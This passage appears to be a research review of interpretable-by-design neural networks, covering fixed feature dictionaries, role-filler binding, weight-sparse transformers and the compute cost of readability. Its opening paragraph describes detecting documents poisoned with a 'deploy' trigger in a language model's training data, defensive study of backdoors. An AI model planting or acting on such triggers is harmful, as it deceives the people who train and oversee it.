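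They then mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones. For each of 120 texts containing "deploy", they ranked the documents by how similar their features were to the text's and counted how many of the top 100 were poisoned. They repeated this with raw states and with the features of SAEs trained on the same model.

All three methods found more poisoned documents for texts with the trigger than for texts without it, but most of the documents they returned were clean. The ParityTransformer's features did about as well as the SAEs', and especially well in later layers such as layer 10, though the researchers had chosen the search settings by testing them on that layer. Because the features come with the model, nobody has to train 12 SAEs first. Still, this kind of poison is easy to look for, because the trigger word appears in both the query and the documents.

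### The price

A ParityTransformer needs several times as much training text as a dense model to reach the same *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Each token also takes longer to process. The table gives the figures for the two-stage versions. Its last row comes from the model cards for the dense models, *vanilla-small-20B* and *vanilla-large-20B*.

| | Small model | Large model |
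|---|---|---|
| Dense model's tokens for about the same loss | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| ParityTransformer's tokens | 20 billion (9.4 times) | 20 billion (6.7 times) |
| Training time per token | 1.47 times | 1.22 times |
| Total training time | about 14 times | about 8 times |
| Extra loss when both train on 20 billion tokens | 0.314 | 0.254 |

Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A difference of 0.254 means the large dense model typically gives that token a probability 29% higher than the ParityTransformer does.

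The third stage raises the time per token to 2.06 times the dense model's at the small size and 1.55 times at the large size. A bottleneck with learned dictionaries of the two-stage size is much slower, at 4.62 and 3.15 times the dense model's time. The largest version of that bottleneck ran out of memory.

The *vanilla-large-20B* card also gives a lower estimate of how much text the ParityTransformer needs compared with a dense model, 3.7 times as much instead of 6.7. This estimate comes from a dense model that matched the ParityTransformer after 5.4 billion tokens, partway through a run planned for 20 billion. The higher estimate is fairer because it compares two finished runs. Training normally ends with a period of smaller and smaller weight changes, which lowers the loss considerably. In the lower estimate, the ParityTransformer had completed this period, but the dense model had not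 begun it. An earlier dense model, *vanilla-24L2048-parity-cold*, matched an earlier ParityTransformer after 3.8 billion tokens, a ratio of about 5.

The ParityTransformer version with the best features has a loss 0.035 higher than that of the version in the table, so its gap from the dense model at 20 billion tokens is 0.289. This version has two additional training goals, and Mack and colleagues used it for most of the interpretability tests on the large model.

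At equal loss, the bottleneck doesn't seem to remove particular abilities. ParityTransformers did at least as well as the dense models on tests such as choosing the most likely ending for a short description. The bottleneck's overhead was smaller for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to predict the overhead for a model hundreds of times larger.

### Would any dictionary do?

Mack and colleagues suggest that the exact choice of directions doesn't matter as long as they are nearly perpendicular, because the model can adapt to whatever dictionary it receives. A good argument supports part of this claim. Rotating the whole dictionary changes every direction but leaves the overlaps between them the same, and a model can compensate by rotating its weights. So only the pattern of overlaps should matter, except for the features tied to single axes.

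That pattern may still be important. Prieto and colleagues found that networks benefit from giving related features overlapping directions, so that "December" raises the reading for "Christmas". In the large ParityTransformer, two related features can overlap by at most 0.045, too little to help much. Losing this benefit could be one reason the model needs more text, and the limit of 48 features per token could be another. Comparing the ParityTransformer with a dense model can't separate these causes, because the dense model has neither a fixed dictionary nor a limit on active features.

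The SAE test scores don't settle the matter either. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as fully trained ones. Even with a random encoder that stayed fixed during training, about 30% of the entries in one type of SAE scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. This could mean that many dictionaries work equally well, or that the tests don't separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Their SAEs were also fitted to states that a model had already learned to produce, whereas the ParityTransformer learns to produce its states and use its dictionary at the same time.

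A direct test would be to train the same model three times, with the formula's dictionary, a random one and a learned one, keeping 48 active features each time. If all three reached the same loss and their features were equally easy to label, the hypothesis would be right. If the learned dictionary did clearly better, part of the drop in performance would come from fixing the directions in advance.

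### Fixed directions with unknown meanings

The formula gives the exact direction of feature 20,000 in a ParityTransformer, but what the feature represents depends on training. A second training run could give the same feature a different meaning, so labels from one model may not apply to another, or even to another layer of the same model.

Researchers also have to work out about 65,000 meanings for each layer of the large model, or about 1.6 million across its 24 layers, counting positive and negative scores separately. They do this as they would for an SAE, and the weaker results on automated interpretation suggest that it is no easier.

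The fixed dictionary does remove the uncertainty about the directions themselves. Two people studying the same ParityTransformer will always get the same list of features for a given token, whereas two SAEs trained on the same dense model may give different lists.

This model can also be compared with alternatives other than SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that individual MLP neurons in ordinary models contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that directly limits the number of active MLP neurons and needs no separate dictionary.

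### What the list leaves out

Within one layer, the 48 listed features are the MLP's entire input at a given token, so nothing missing from the list can affect its output there. No SAE trained afterwards can guarantee this. Some listed features may still have no effect on the output, since the bottleneck always passes on 48, even for a token where fewer would be enough.

The guarantee doesn't cover the whole model, because information can bypass the bottleneck. The residual stream carries the full state past each MLP to the next layer, and attention reads from that full state. A feature that isn't on any list could move from one token to another through attention and still affect the final prediction. Mack and colleagues also tried putting a bottleneck before attention. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret, so they left it out. They suggest that MLPs suit sparse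 features better, and that researchers understand less about how to break attention into parts.

Knowing what an MLP reads also doesn't explain how the MLP uses it. The dot product of a feature's vector with a neuron's input weights measures how strongly that feature affects the neuron. But a neuron in the large model has only 2,048 input weights for 32,768 possible features, so training can't set its response to each feature separately. A neuron tuned to a single feature will also respond slightly to thousands of others.

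Turner, Wu and Batson argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that this problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect set of features. Some of the calculated connections would be *interference weights*, which don't help the model and may harm it. These weights can be large enough to look purposeful even when they connect two features that never occur together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. To find out which connections in a ParityTransformer matter, researchers would still have to observe which features are active together and test what happens when they change.

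## Networks trained with binding inside

The ParityTransformer adds feature vectors but never binds them, so it has no built-in way to record which role each item fills. Several groups have trained networks that bind roles to fillers as part of their computation. All are small compared with today's language models, and the largest whose size we know has 49 million weights.

These networks are easier to read if their designers named every role and filler before training. A reader can then list the contents of a state directly, but the state can only represent what the designers anticipated. If the network learned its roles during training, someone has to interpret them afterwards, as with the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

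### Roles named before training

Raven's matrices are a common intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3×3 grid of pictures made of simple shapes, with the last picture missing. The rows follow hidden rules, and the test-taker chooses the missing picture from a set of candidates. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) built a solver whose vocabulary covers everything these pictures can contain.

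The solver uses a random vector of 512 signs for each of 5 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions. An object is the product of four of these vectors, such as **triangle** ⊙ **large** ⊙ **grey** ⊙ **centre**, and a picture is the sum of its objects. The solver needs no separate role vector for "colour" because each vector belongs to only one attribute. The dictionary of all 6,600 possible products stays fixed. Only ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, is trained, and it learns to turn each picture into the matching sum.

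Comparing this sum with the dictionary gives probabilities for each object's shape, size, colour and position. The solver then uses binding to test the possible rules. For example, it encodes the number of objects in a picture by repeated binding, as Dhanraj and Eliasmith do with digits. To test whether a row's first two numbers add up to its third, it binds their vectors and compares the result with the vector for the third. It applies the most probable rule for each attribute to the last row and picks the candidate closest to the result. Someone checking a wrong answer can therefore see whether the network misread a picture or the solver chose the wrong rule.

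This readability didn't reduce accuracy. On the RAVEN collection of puzzles, the solver got 87.7% right, compared with 87.2% for SCL, an ordinary neural network. RAVEN has a flaw that lets a network guess the answer from the choices alone. On I-RAVEN, which removes the flaw, the solver scored 88.1% and SCL 83.9%. However, the designers helped the solver considerably by giving it the full list of possible rules and training it with the correct rules for each puzzle as well as the correct answer.

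The code also prevented the image network from recognising an object whose combination of attributes was missing from the training pictures, even if each attribute had appeared in them separately. This happened because binding by multiplication makes **triangle** ⊙ **large** ⊙ **grey** ⊙ **centre** unlike the vector for any other object, including one that differs only in colour. Hersche and colleagues improved accuracy on such objects to as much as 72% by adding other terms to the product.

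Raven's puzzles suit a fixed vocabulary because a program generates them from a known list of attributes and rules. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is much less predictable. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and apply the same change to a new grid. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) encode the objects in a grid as holographic reduced representations (HRRs) with named slots, and search for a short program that makes the change.

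Their code can also represent positions. The point (*x*, *y*) is encoded as **X**ˣ ∗ **Y**ʸ, where **X**³ means three copies of **X** bound together, and a Fourier transform extends this to fractional powers. Binding two such vectors adds their coordinates, so moving an object takes a single binding.

The solver got 94.5% on Sort-of-ARC and 83.1% on 1D-ARC, two simpler versions of the test. On 1D-ARC it beat GPT-4, a much larger but by then fairly old language model, with a tiny fraction of the computation. On the first full version of ARC, it solved only 10.8% of the training tasks and 3.0% of the evaluation tasks, while people solve about 85%. This is probably partly because nobody can list in advance every kind of object and change that ARC's tasks use, though the search for programs may also have failed.

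### Roles that training creates

Designers can fix only the binding operation and let the network learn what its symbols and roles mean. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) did this in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, with a network that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. For each word, the network selects from 100 symbols and 20 roles and binds the selections with an outer product, forming a tensor product representation (TPR). It can blend several symbols or roles, but a training penalty pushes it towards one of each. No meanings are assigned to the symbols and roles beforehand, and training uses no information about grammar.

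Many of the roles nevertheless came to resemble grammatical categories. Determiners such as "the" and "an" made up 96% of the words that strongly activated role 9. Role 10 separated "areas" from "area" every time, and role 6 was more active for "he" than for "him". Some symbols also had clear meanings, such as occupations, or countries and regions.

The researchers traced one wrong answer to a misread word. Asked what type of TV show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord". It had given "Who" the symbol it normally used for "who" at the start of a question, so it answered as if asked who the Doctor is.

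But the labels miss many of the words they describe. Of the words assigned to role 17, 82% were verbs or adjectives, yet only 4% of verbs received that role, so a word without it may well be a verb. The symbol for months covered every "March" and "June" but no "May" or "September", and the words closest to it included "kilometre" and "slavery". Another symbol had no identifiable meaning.

Palangi and colleagues conclude that this readability doesn't reduce performance. On the test questions, their network gave exactly the right answer 66.6% of the time, against 67.1% for BiDAF, the ordinary network they had modified. On a separate validation set, it scored one point higher than BiDAF. However, these scores come from a version with 600 symbols and 100 roles. The researchers interpreted the smaller version, whose scores they don't give, so they haven't shown that one network is both this accurate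 and this readable.

Each word's state in this network holds only one bound pair. *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) points out this limit and describes a network that can store several. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (2017) applies unbinding to image captioning. Its network produces an unbinding vector for each word of the caption, and this vector predicts the word's part of speech. The network also scored higher than ordinary recurrent networks on standard measures of caption quality.

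*Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) adds binding to a transformer. Each attention head in the resulting model, the TP-Transformer, computes a role vector from the current token's state. The head then multiplies its usual output, a weighted average of values, by this vector, entry by entry. Adding up the results from all the heads gives a sum of bound pairs.

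They trained several versions on 56 types of maths problem and tested them on new problems, some similar to the training problems and some that went beyond them, for example by using larger numbers.

| Model | Weights | Similar problems | Problems beyond training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
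| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

Binding helped a little. The version closest in size to the ordinary transformer, with 43.0 million weights, scored 1.0 point higher on similar problems but 1.2 points lower on the others. The smallest version nearly matched the ordinary transformer with a third fewer weights. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger advantage on mixed arithmetic, 83% against 61%, but that TP-Transformer had trained for more than twice as many steps as the ordinary transformer.

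The TP-Transformer's roles are harder to read than those of Palangi's network, because each head can produce any role vector instead of choosing from a list. Schlag and colleagues collected the role vectors that one head in the last layer produced for 128 arithmetic problems, then sorted them into 20 groups by similarity. Some groups contained digits from numerators and others contained digits from denominators. When one fraction was divided by another, the numerator and denominator roles swapped in the second fraction, as they should if the network treats division as multiplication by the inverse. This is a convincing interpretation of one head, but the encoder alone has 48 heads, and nobody has listed the roles they use.

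### Binding for speed

Some designers add binding to reduce computation rather than to make a network easier to read. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, wanted to detect malicious software in files of over 100,000 bytes, for which this much computation is impractical. Their Hrrformer binds each token's key to its value and adds all the pairs into one vector. It then unbinds this vector with each query, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length.

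A sum of thousands of pairs in a short vector is extremely noisy. When Alam and colleagues used the unbound vectors directly, the network did no better than random guessing. So they compare each unbound vector with the token's original value and use the similarity only to decide how much weight that value gets. Because the noise is about equally strong for every token, the softmax that computes the weights largely cancels it.

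On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs, the Hrrformer averaged 60.8% with no more weights than the standard models for these tests, while an ordinary transformer averaged 54.4%. The highest-scoring model in the comparison, Luna-256, averaged 62.0% but trained far more slowly. The Hrrformer is a little more readable than the ordinary transformer in one respect, because arranging its attention weights for a picture in a square often revealed the outline of an aeroplane or a horse. But its keys and values are unnamed learned vectors that no codebook lists, so the bound sum itself is no easier to read.

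### An autoencoder with fixed roles and learned fillers

Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, fix the role vectors but let training decide what they mean. Their network is an *autoencoder*, which compresses a picture into a state and then rebuilds the picture from it. It has 15.4 million weights and works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a vector **z** of 512 numbers.
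2. The network unbinds **z** with each of nine random role vectors, **s**₁ to **s**₉, which never change. This gives nine noisy fillers.
3. A small denoising network processes each filler, and cleanup replaces the result with the nearest of 512 vectors in a learned codebook.
4. The network binds each clean filler **v**ᵢ to its role again and adds up the pairs: **ẑ** = **s**₁ ∗ **v**₁ + … + **s**₉ ∗ **v**₉.
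5. The decoder rebuilds the picture from **ẑ**.

Each role and its filler form a *slot*. Training uses no labels; it rewards accurate pictures, keeps the noisy fillers close to codebook entries, and pushes the fillers and the codebook towards the average and variance expected of HRR vectors.

Nine codebook numbers therefore fully describe the decoder's input. The ParityTransformer guarantees a complete list only for the input to each feed-forward block, but here the list covers the whole path from the encoder to the decoder. The drawback is that each picture must fit into nine choices among 512 entries, or 81 bits.

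### How noisy the slots are

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues calculate how much noise unbinding adds when a state contains *m* bound pairs of random vectors with *d* entries. The right filler has a variance of 1/*d* per entry. HRRs unbind only approximately, which adds noise of about the same variance, and so does each of the other *m* − 1 pairs. The total noise is therefore

1/*d* + (*m* − 1)/*d* = *m*/*d*

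and the signal-to-noise ratio is (1/*d*) / (*m*/*d*) = 1/*m*.

With nine slots, the noise is nine times as powerful as the signal, and the recovered filler has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the right one. But in 512 dimensions, its cosine similarity with a wrong filler is typically about ±0.04, so cleanup would almost always find the right entry if the codebook were random.

Longer vectors make cleanup more reliable, as in other designed codes, but they don't improve the ratio. The researchers also prove that the total information that can pass through unbinding approaches a fixed limit as *m* grows, so extra slots mostly divide the same capacity into noisier parts. They therefore used about 1.5 slots for each property of the pictures, rather than the two used in earlier work.

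The calculation assumes that the state is a sum of random bound pairs. This is roughly true of **ẑ**, which the network builds that way, but nothing forces the encoder to produce such a **z**. The researchers tried a penalty that pushed **z** towards the statistics of an HRR sum, but the slots separated the properties of the pictures better without it.

### Whether each slot holds one property

A *disentangled* state stores each property of a picture separately. For instance, one slot holds the colour of the wall and another the shape of the object. The researchers tested this on four sets of pictures with known properties, comparing the HRR network with four other autoencoders of about 14.9 million weights. Two of these, VQ-VAE and QLAE, also use cleanup but have no binding. The table shows modularity scores, which are 1 if every slot depends on only one property.

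| Network | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| QLAE | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The HRR network also had the best average for compactness (whether each property occupies few slots), at 0.54 against 0.51 for β-TCVAE. It tied with VQ-VAE at 0.88 for explicitness (whether a simple readout can recover each property). Its weakest results were on Falcor3D, where VQ-VAE was more explicit and both β-VAE and β-TCVAE were clearly more compact. The HRR network also ranked first on average on an older set of three measures, though the paper gives two different sets of figures for some of the competing networks.

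The lead in modularity is small. Each score is an average over five training runs, and the margins of error overlap with those of the nearest competitor on all four sets. The researchers also left out Tripod, a successor to QLAE with strong published results, because they couldn't reproduce those results reliably. An average of 0.68 also means many slots still mix properties.

It is also unclear whether binding causes the improvement. Unbinding alone can't separate the properties. Almost every role vector has an exact inverse, so each noisy filler still contains all the information in **z**. The separation has to come from the denoising and cleanup that follow, which reduce each slot to one of 512 entries.

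The researchers argue that unbinding helps because it makes the slots nearly independent, and they prove a limit on how dependent the slots can be. But the proof requires extra random noise in each slot, which their description of the network doesn't include. With nine slots and 512 entries, the limit is small only if this noise is about a hundred times as powerful as the fillers. A better test would be to replace the binding with some other fixed transformation for each slot and see whether modularity fell.

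### Added noise and swapped slots

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the states and measured how well each network could still rebuild the pictures. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from +20 decibels, where the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise, to −20 decibels, where it is one hundredth as powerful. The HRR network did best overall, but VQ-VAE came close on most sets, and both did much better than the other three.

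This suggests that most of the robustness comes from cleanup rather than binding. Noise changes the recovered filler only if it makes a different codebook entry the closest match. If the fillers are random vectors and the noise arrives before cleanup, we estimate that cleanup would still choose the right entry about 95% of the time at 0 decibels, where the noise and the signal are equally powerful. At −20 decibels, it would almost always choose a wrong one.

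The researchers also replaced the filler in one slot of a picture's state with the filler from the same slot of another picture's state, then decoded the result. If the slots are disentangled, this should change one property or none, since there are more slots than properties. In the examples they show, swaps in the HRR network usually changed only one property, while swaps in QLAE sometimes also rotated the object. When they swapped the slots one after another until the first picture had become the second, QLAE and β-VAE produced a light blue wall at some steps, although neither picture had one, and the HRR network made no errors of this kind.

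These examples come from the training run with the highest modularity, and the researchers judged them by eye without counting successes. As with the ParityTransformer's features, a reader can't tell what the slots mean from the fixed vectors, and has to change a slot's filler and look at the picture, as in this test. That is manageable for nine slots and simple scenes, but the 512 codebook entries need interpreting too, and an entry may mean different things in different slots.

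### No large language model so far

We found no large language model trained with role-filler binding built in, though a company could have trained one without publishing it. The nearest example we found is *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations* (2024), which replaces a transformer's attention with a form of binding and reports better results than an ordinary transformer on a language-modelling task. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reviews many earlier networks that use vector-symbolic operations, including image networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Most address a specific problem, such as speed, model size or privacy, and none is a large language model.

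The ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the largest TP-Transformer, so a fixed dictionary has been tested in language modelling at a much larger scale than built-in binding.

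## What built-in readability costs in capability

The binding networks mostly matched the accuracy of ordinary networks, but only at small sizes and on narrow tasks. Larger tests of how much readability reduces capability come from language models whose designers restricted something else, such as the weights or the vectors passed between layers. We can measure this reduction by how much more computation the readable model needs to reach the same loss, or by how much worse it performs after the same computation.

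A small difference in loss can hide a large difference in computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained language models at several budgets, with and without a readable layer. For ordinary left-to-right models, the lowest loss they could reach at each budget followed the curve

loss ∝ compute^(−0.060)

On this curve, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 18% more compute, and a 10% difference to about 4.9 times as much. The conversion is rough because the exponent would differ for other data, but it explains why a small gap in loss can take much more compute to close.

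### Four prices

Figures are also available for three designs besides the ParityTransformer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI in which most of the weights are zero. Madsen and colleagues' company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, which expresses its last internal state as a sum of concepts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studies toy mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of their many sub-networks ("experts").

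| Design | What becomes readable | Largest model | Measured price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single weights and the circuits they form | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute for comparable capability |
| ParityTransformer | The input to each feed-forward block | 1.3 billion parameters | About 8 times the training time for about the same loss |
| Steerling-8B | The last state before the output | 8 billion parameters | Average score 11% below models trained with 2–16 times the compute |
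| Toy mixture of experts | Which features share a space | 100 features in 20 dimensions | Error 0.03–0.08 higher with the same number of weights |

Designers measured the drawbacks of their own designs, and the figures aren't all comparable. A weight-sparse transformer needs more compute every time someone uses it, while most of the ParityTransformer's overhead is extra training text, which is needed only once. We can't tell from Steerling's score how its concepts affect capability, because nobody trained the same model without them. The error in the toy models is measured on artificial numbers and can't be converted into compute.

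### Leaving each neuron a few connections

A neuron with thousands of weights can easily serve many features at once. Gao and colleagues make this harder by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, they keep about one weight in 1,000. They also allow at most a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. They trained the models, which otherwise resemble GPT-2, on Python code.

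To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

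A different circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. The extra compute was useful here because reading a sparse model led the researchers to a weakness in ordinary ones.

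*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually. The circuits need more caution. A replication on simple English stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but some of these circuits misrepresented the model. For the nonsensical task of continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about ten parts.

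The same replication tested sentences in which a pronoun had to match the first of two people. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, where a circuit can succeed by outputting the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. These failures come from the circuit search, not from sparse training. But circuit size is the main measure of what the extra compute achieves, so the failures make that benefit less certain than the amount of compute required.

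The cost also depends on the model's width. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider model had smaller circuits and a lower loss. So far, the researchers have struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model to match the dense one, with "bridges" that translate the states of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They suggest building such a sparse model for one important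 kind of behaviour, such as deception, because this would take less compute than covering everything a large model does.

### From sense vectors to named concepts

Some earlier language models made their internal vectors readable rather than their weights. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. One of these, Codebook Features by Tamkin and colleagues, approximates each internal state with a few vectors from a codebook. The codebook is learned in training, so a person still has to work out what its entries mean. The tests covered only fairly small models and a few tasks.

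The Backpack language model, by Hewitt and colleagues (2023), gives every word several fixed "sense vectors" for its different meanings. The context determines only how much weight each sense gets, and the output depends on the weighted sum. Changing one sense vector therefore changes what that sense contributes in every sentence, in proportion to its weight. But the sum doesn't show how the network computed the weights.

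Steerling-8B has a similar strength and a similar gap. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it generates text by filling in masked tokens, in its case in blocks of 64. Just before the output, it splits the state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts created in training, and *ε* is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once. The output layer is linear, so each concept's contribution to the score of each possible token can be calculated exactly. But an ordinary transformer computes *h*, and the list of active concepts doesn't show how it does so.

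Unlike the ParityTransformer, Steerling has fixed meanings and learns their vectors during training. To supply the meanings, Madsen and colleagues extracted concepts from millions of documents, then used a second model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with those concepts.

The design still has superposition by the usual definition, because 134,928 concepts share 4,096 dimensions, although the designers write that giving each concept its own vector sidesteps it. The codebook is known, but its entries overlap heavily, especially those for unnamed concepts. To save memory, the designers build all 101,196 of the unnamed concepts' vectors from only 256 basic ones, which puts about 395 concepts in each dimension.

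### How much does Steerling's concept layer restrict?

The remainder *ε* is whatever the two lists of concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original state. The concept layer therefore blocks no information from reaching the output when Steerling generates text normally. Training randomly drops the remainder, which discourages the model from relying on it but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Madsen and colleagues also tried a version with no remainder, which would have made the concept lists complete, but it lost so much capability that they kept the remainder.

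They report that concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to a token's score. This measure ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts then account for 90% by this measure, although the final score is 2 and the remainder supplies half of it. The figure also combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output a reader could explain in words.

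Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability adds a small, fixed offset to the loss, not a penalty that grows with scale. For left-to-right models, the exponent in the loss curve was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. They attribute most of this difference to a handicap at the smallest sizes, so it is weak evidence that readable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. The handicap shrinks in larger models because the concept layer takes up a smaller share of the parameters, about 89% when the rest of the model has 10 million but 4% in Steerling.

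This is good evidence that the concept layer takes up little room at scale. It is weaker evidence about capability, because exponents describe how fast the loss falls, not how far apart two models' losses are. The budgets at which both kinds of model were tested also span only a factor of about ten, and Steerling's budget was roughly 700 times the largest of them.

Steerling scored lower than similar models on benchmarks, but the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from its built-in concepts. It averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 57.8%. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The other models had more compute, and Steerling's main training text contained little mathematics or code. An overly aggressive masking schedule also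 lowered some of its scores until a later stage of training repaired them.

One smaller comparison isolates the effect of making concepts easier to use. Madsen and colleagues repeated a 10-billion-token training run with extra phases that taught the model to respond when someone strengthens a concept. No score on the five benchmarks changed by more than 1.6 percentage points, and some rose, so the extra phases seem to have reduced capability very little.

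### The case for an unavoidable cost

Superposition is useful to a network, so preventing it seems bound to reduce what the network can do. Suppose a model needs a million features, and the *i*-th most common one occurs in proportion to 1/*i*, roughly as words do. If the features can't overlap, a model with 4,096 dimensions can represent only the 4,096 most common, and misses about 38% of all occurrences. Doubling the width reduces this to about 33%.

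A model can represent all million features if they overlap along random directions. The average squared overlap between two features is then 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width halves the interference. If interference is a main source of a model's loss, overlapping features partly explain why wider models predict better, and a design that forbids overlap wastes much of its width.

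Weight-sparse transformers offer some support for this. Even with so few connections, they don't have a separate neuron for every concept, and on harder tasks some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, though they also think much wider models might not need it.

A readable code can let features overlap, as designed codes, the ParityTransformer and Steerling all do. The argument about wasted width therefore applies only to designs that give each feature its own space. If the others lose capability, the loss must have another cause, such as the ParityTransformer's limit on how far related features can overlap.

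Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go further and call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. They derive conditions under which an interpretable model can represent any function that an opaque model can, and report that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones. This helps answer the claim that readable models are incapable of some tasks, but they may still need more training, because two models that can represent the same functions can need very different amounts of training to learn them. Their design also has a residual part alongside the interpretable one, so, as with Steerling, we need to know how much that part contributes to the model's performance.

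### Less interference from the same weights

If interference hurts a network, reducing it could improve both performance and readability. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this by adding neurons without adding nonzero weights. In their simplest example, a network with only eight neurons had to decide whether all four inputs in any of eight groups were on. Each group is a feature.

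The original network was right 78.7% of the time. The researchers then split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% even when they divided the inputs at random.

Random splitting helps because it separates features from each other more often than it breaks up a single feature. The four inputs of one group all land in the same half about one time in eight. Two groups still interfere fully only if all eight of their inputs land in the same half, which happens about one time in 128. A network with enough neurons will therefore still have some that detect each group, but far fewer that confuse two groups.

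The improvement was largest when many features shared few neurons. With eight neurons, it levelled off beyond about 16 groups. Kong and colleagues also report higher accuracy from widening image classifiers in the same way, but they tested only small networks and no transformers. These results, together with the finding that wider weight-sparse transformers have both smaller circuits and lower loss, are fairly strong evidence that a given gain in readability doesn't always require the same loss in performance.

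The comparison doesn't show that readability comes without a tradeoff, because it holds constant the number of nonzero weights but not the amount of computation. A matrix with twice as many rows and half its entries zero generally takes longer to multiply on today's chips than the original. Kong and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is often moving the nonzero weights from memory, in which case the wider network would take little extra time.

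Mixtures of experts are wide but run well on current hardware, because the chip skips whole experts instead of scattered weights. Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini all use them for efficiency. In toy versions, features in different experts can't interfere with each other. Chaudhari and colleagues found that these models had fewer features per dimension than a dense network with the same total number of weights, and that superposition decreased as the number of experts increased.

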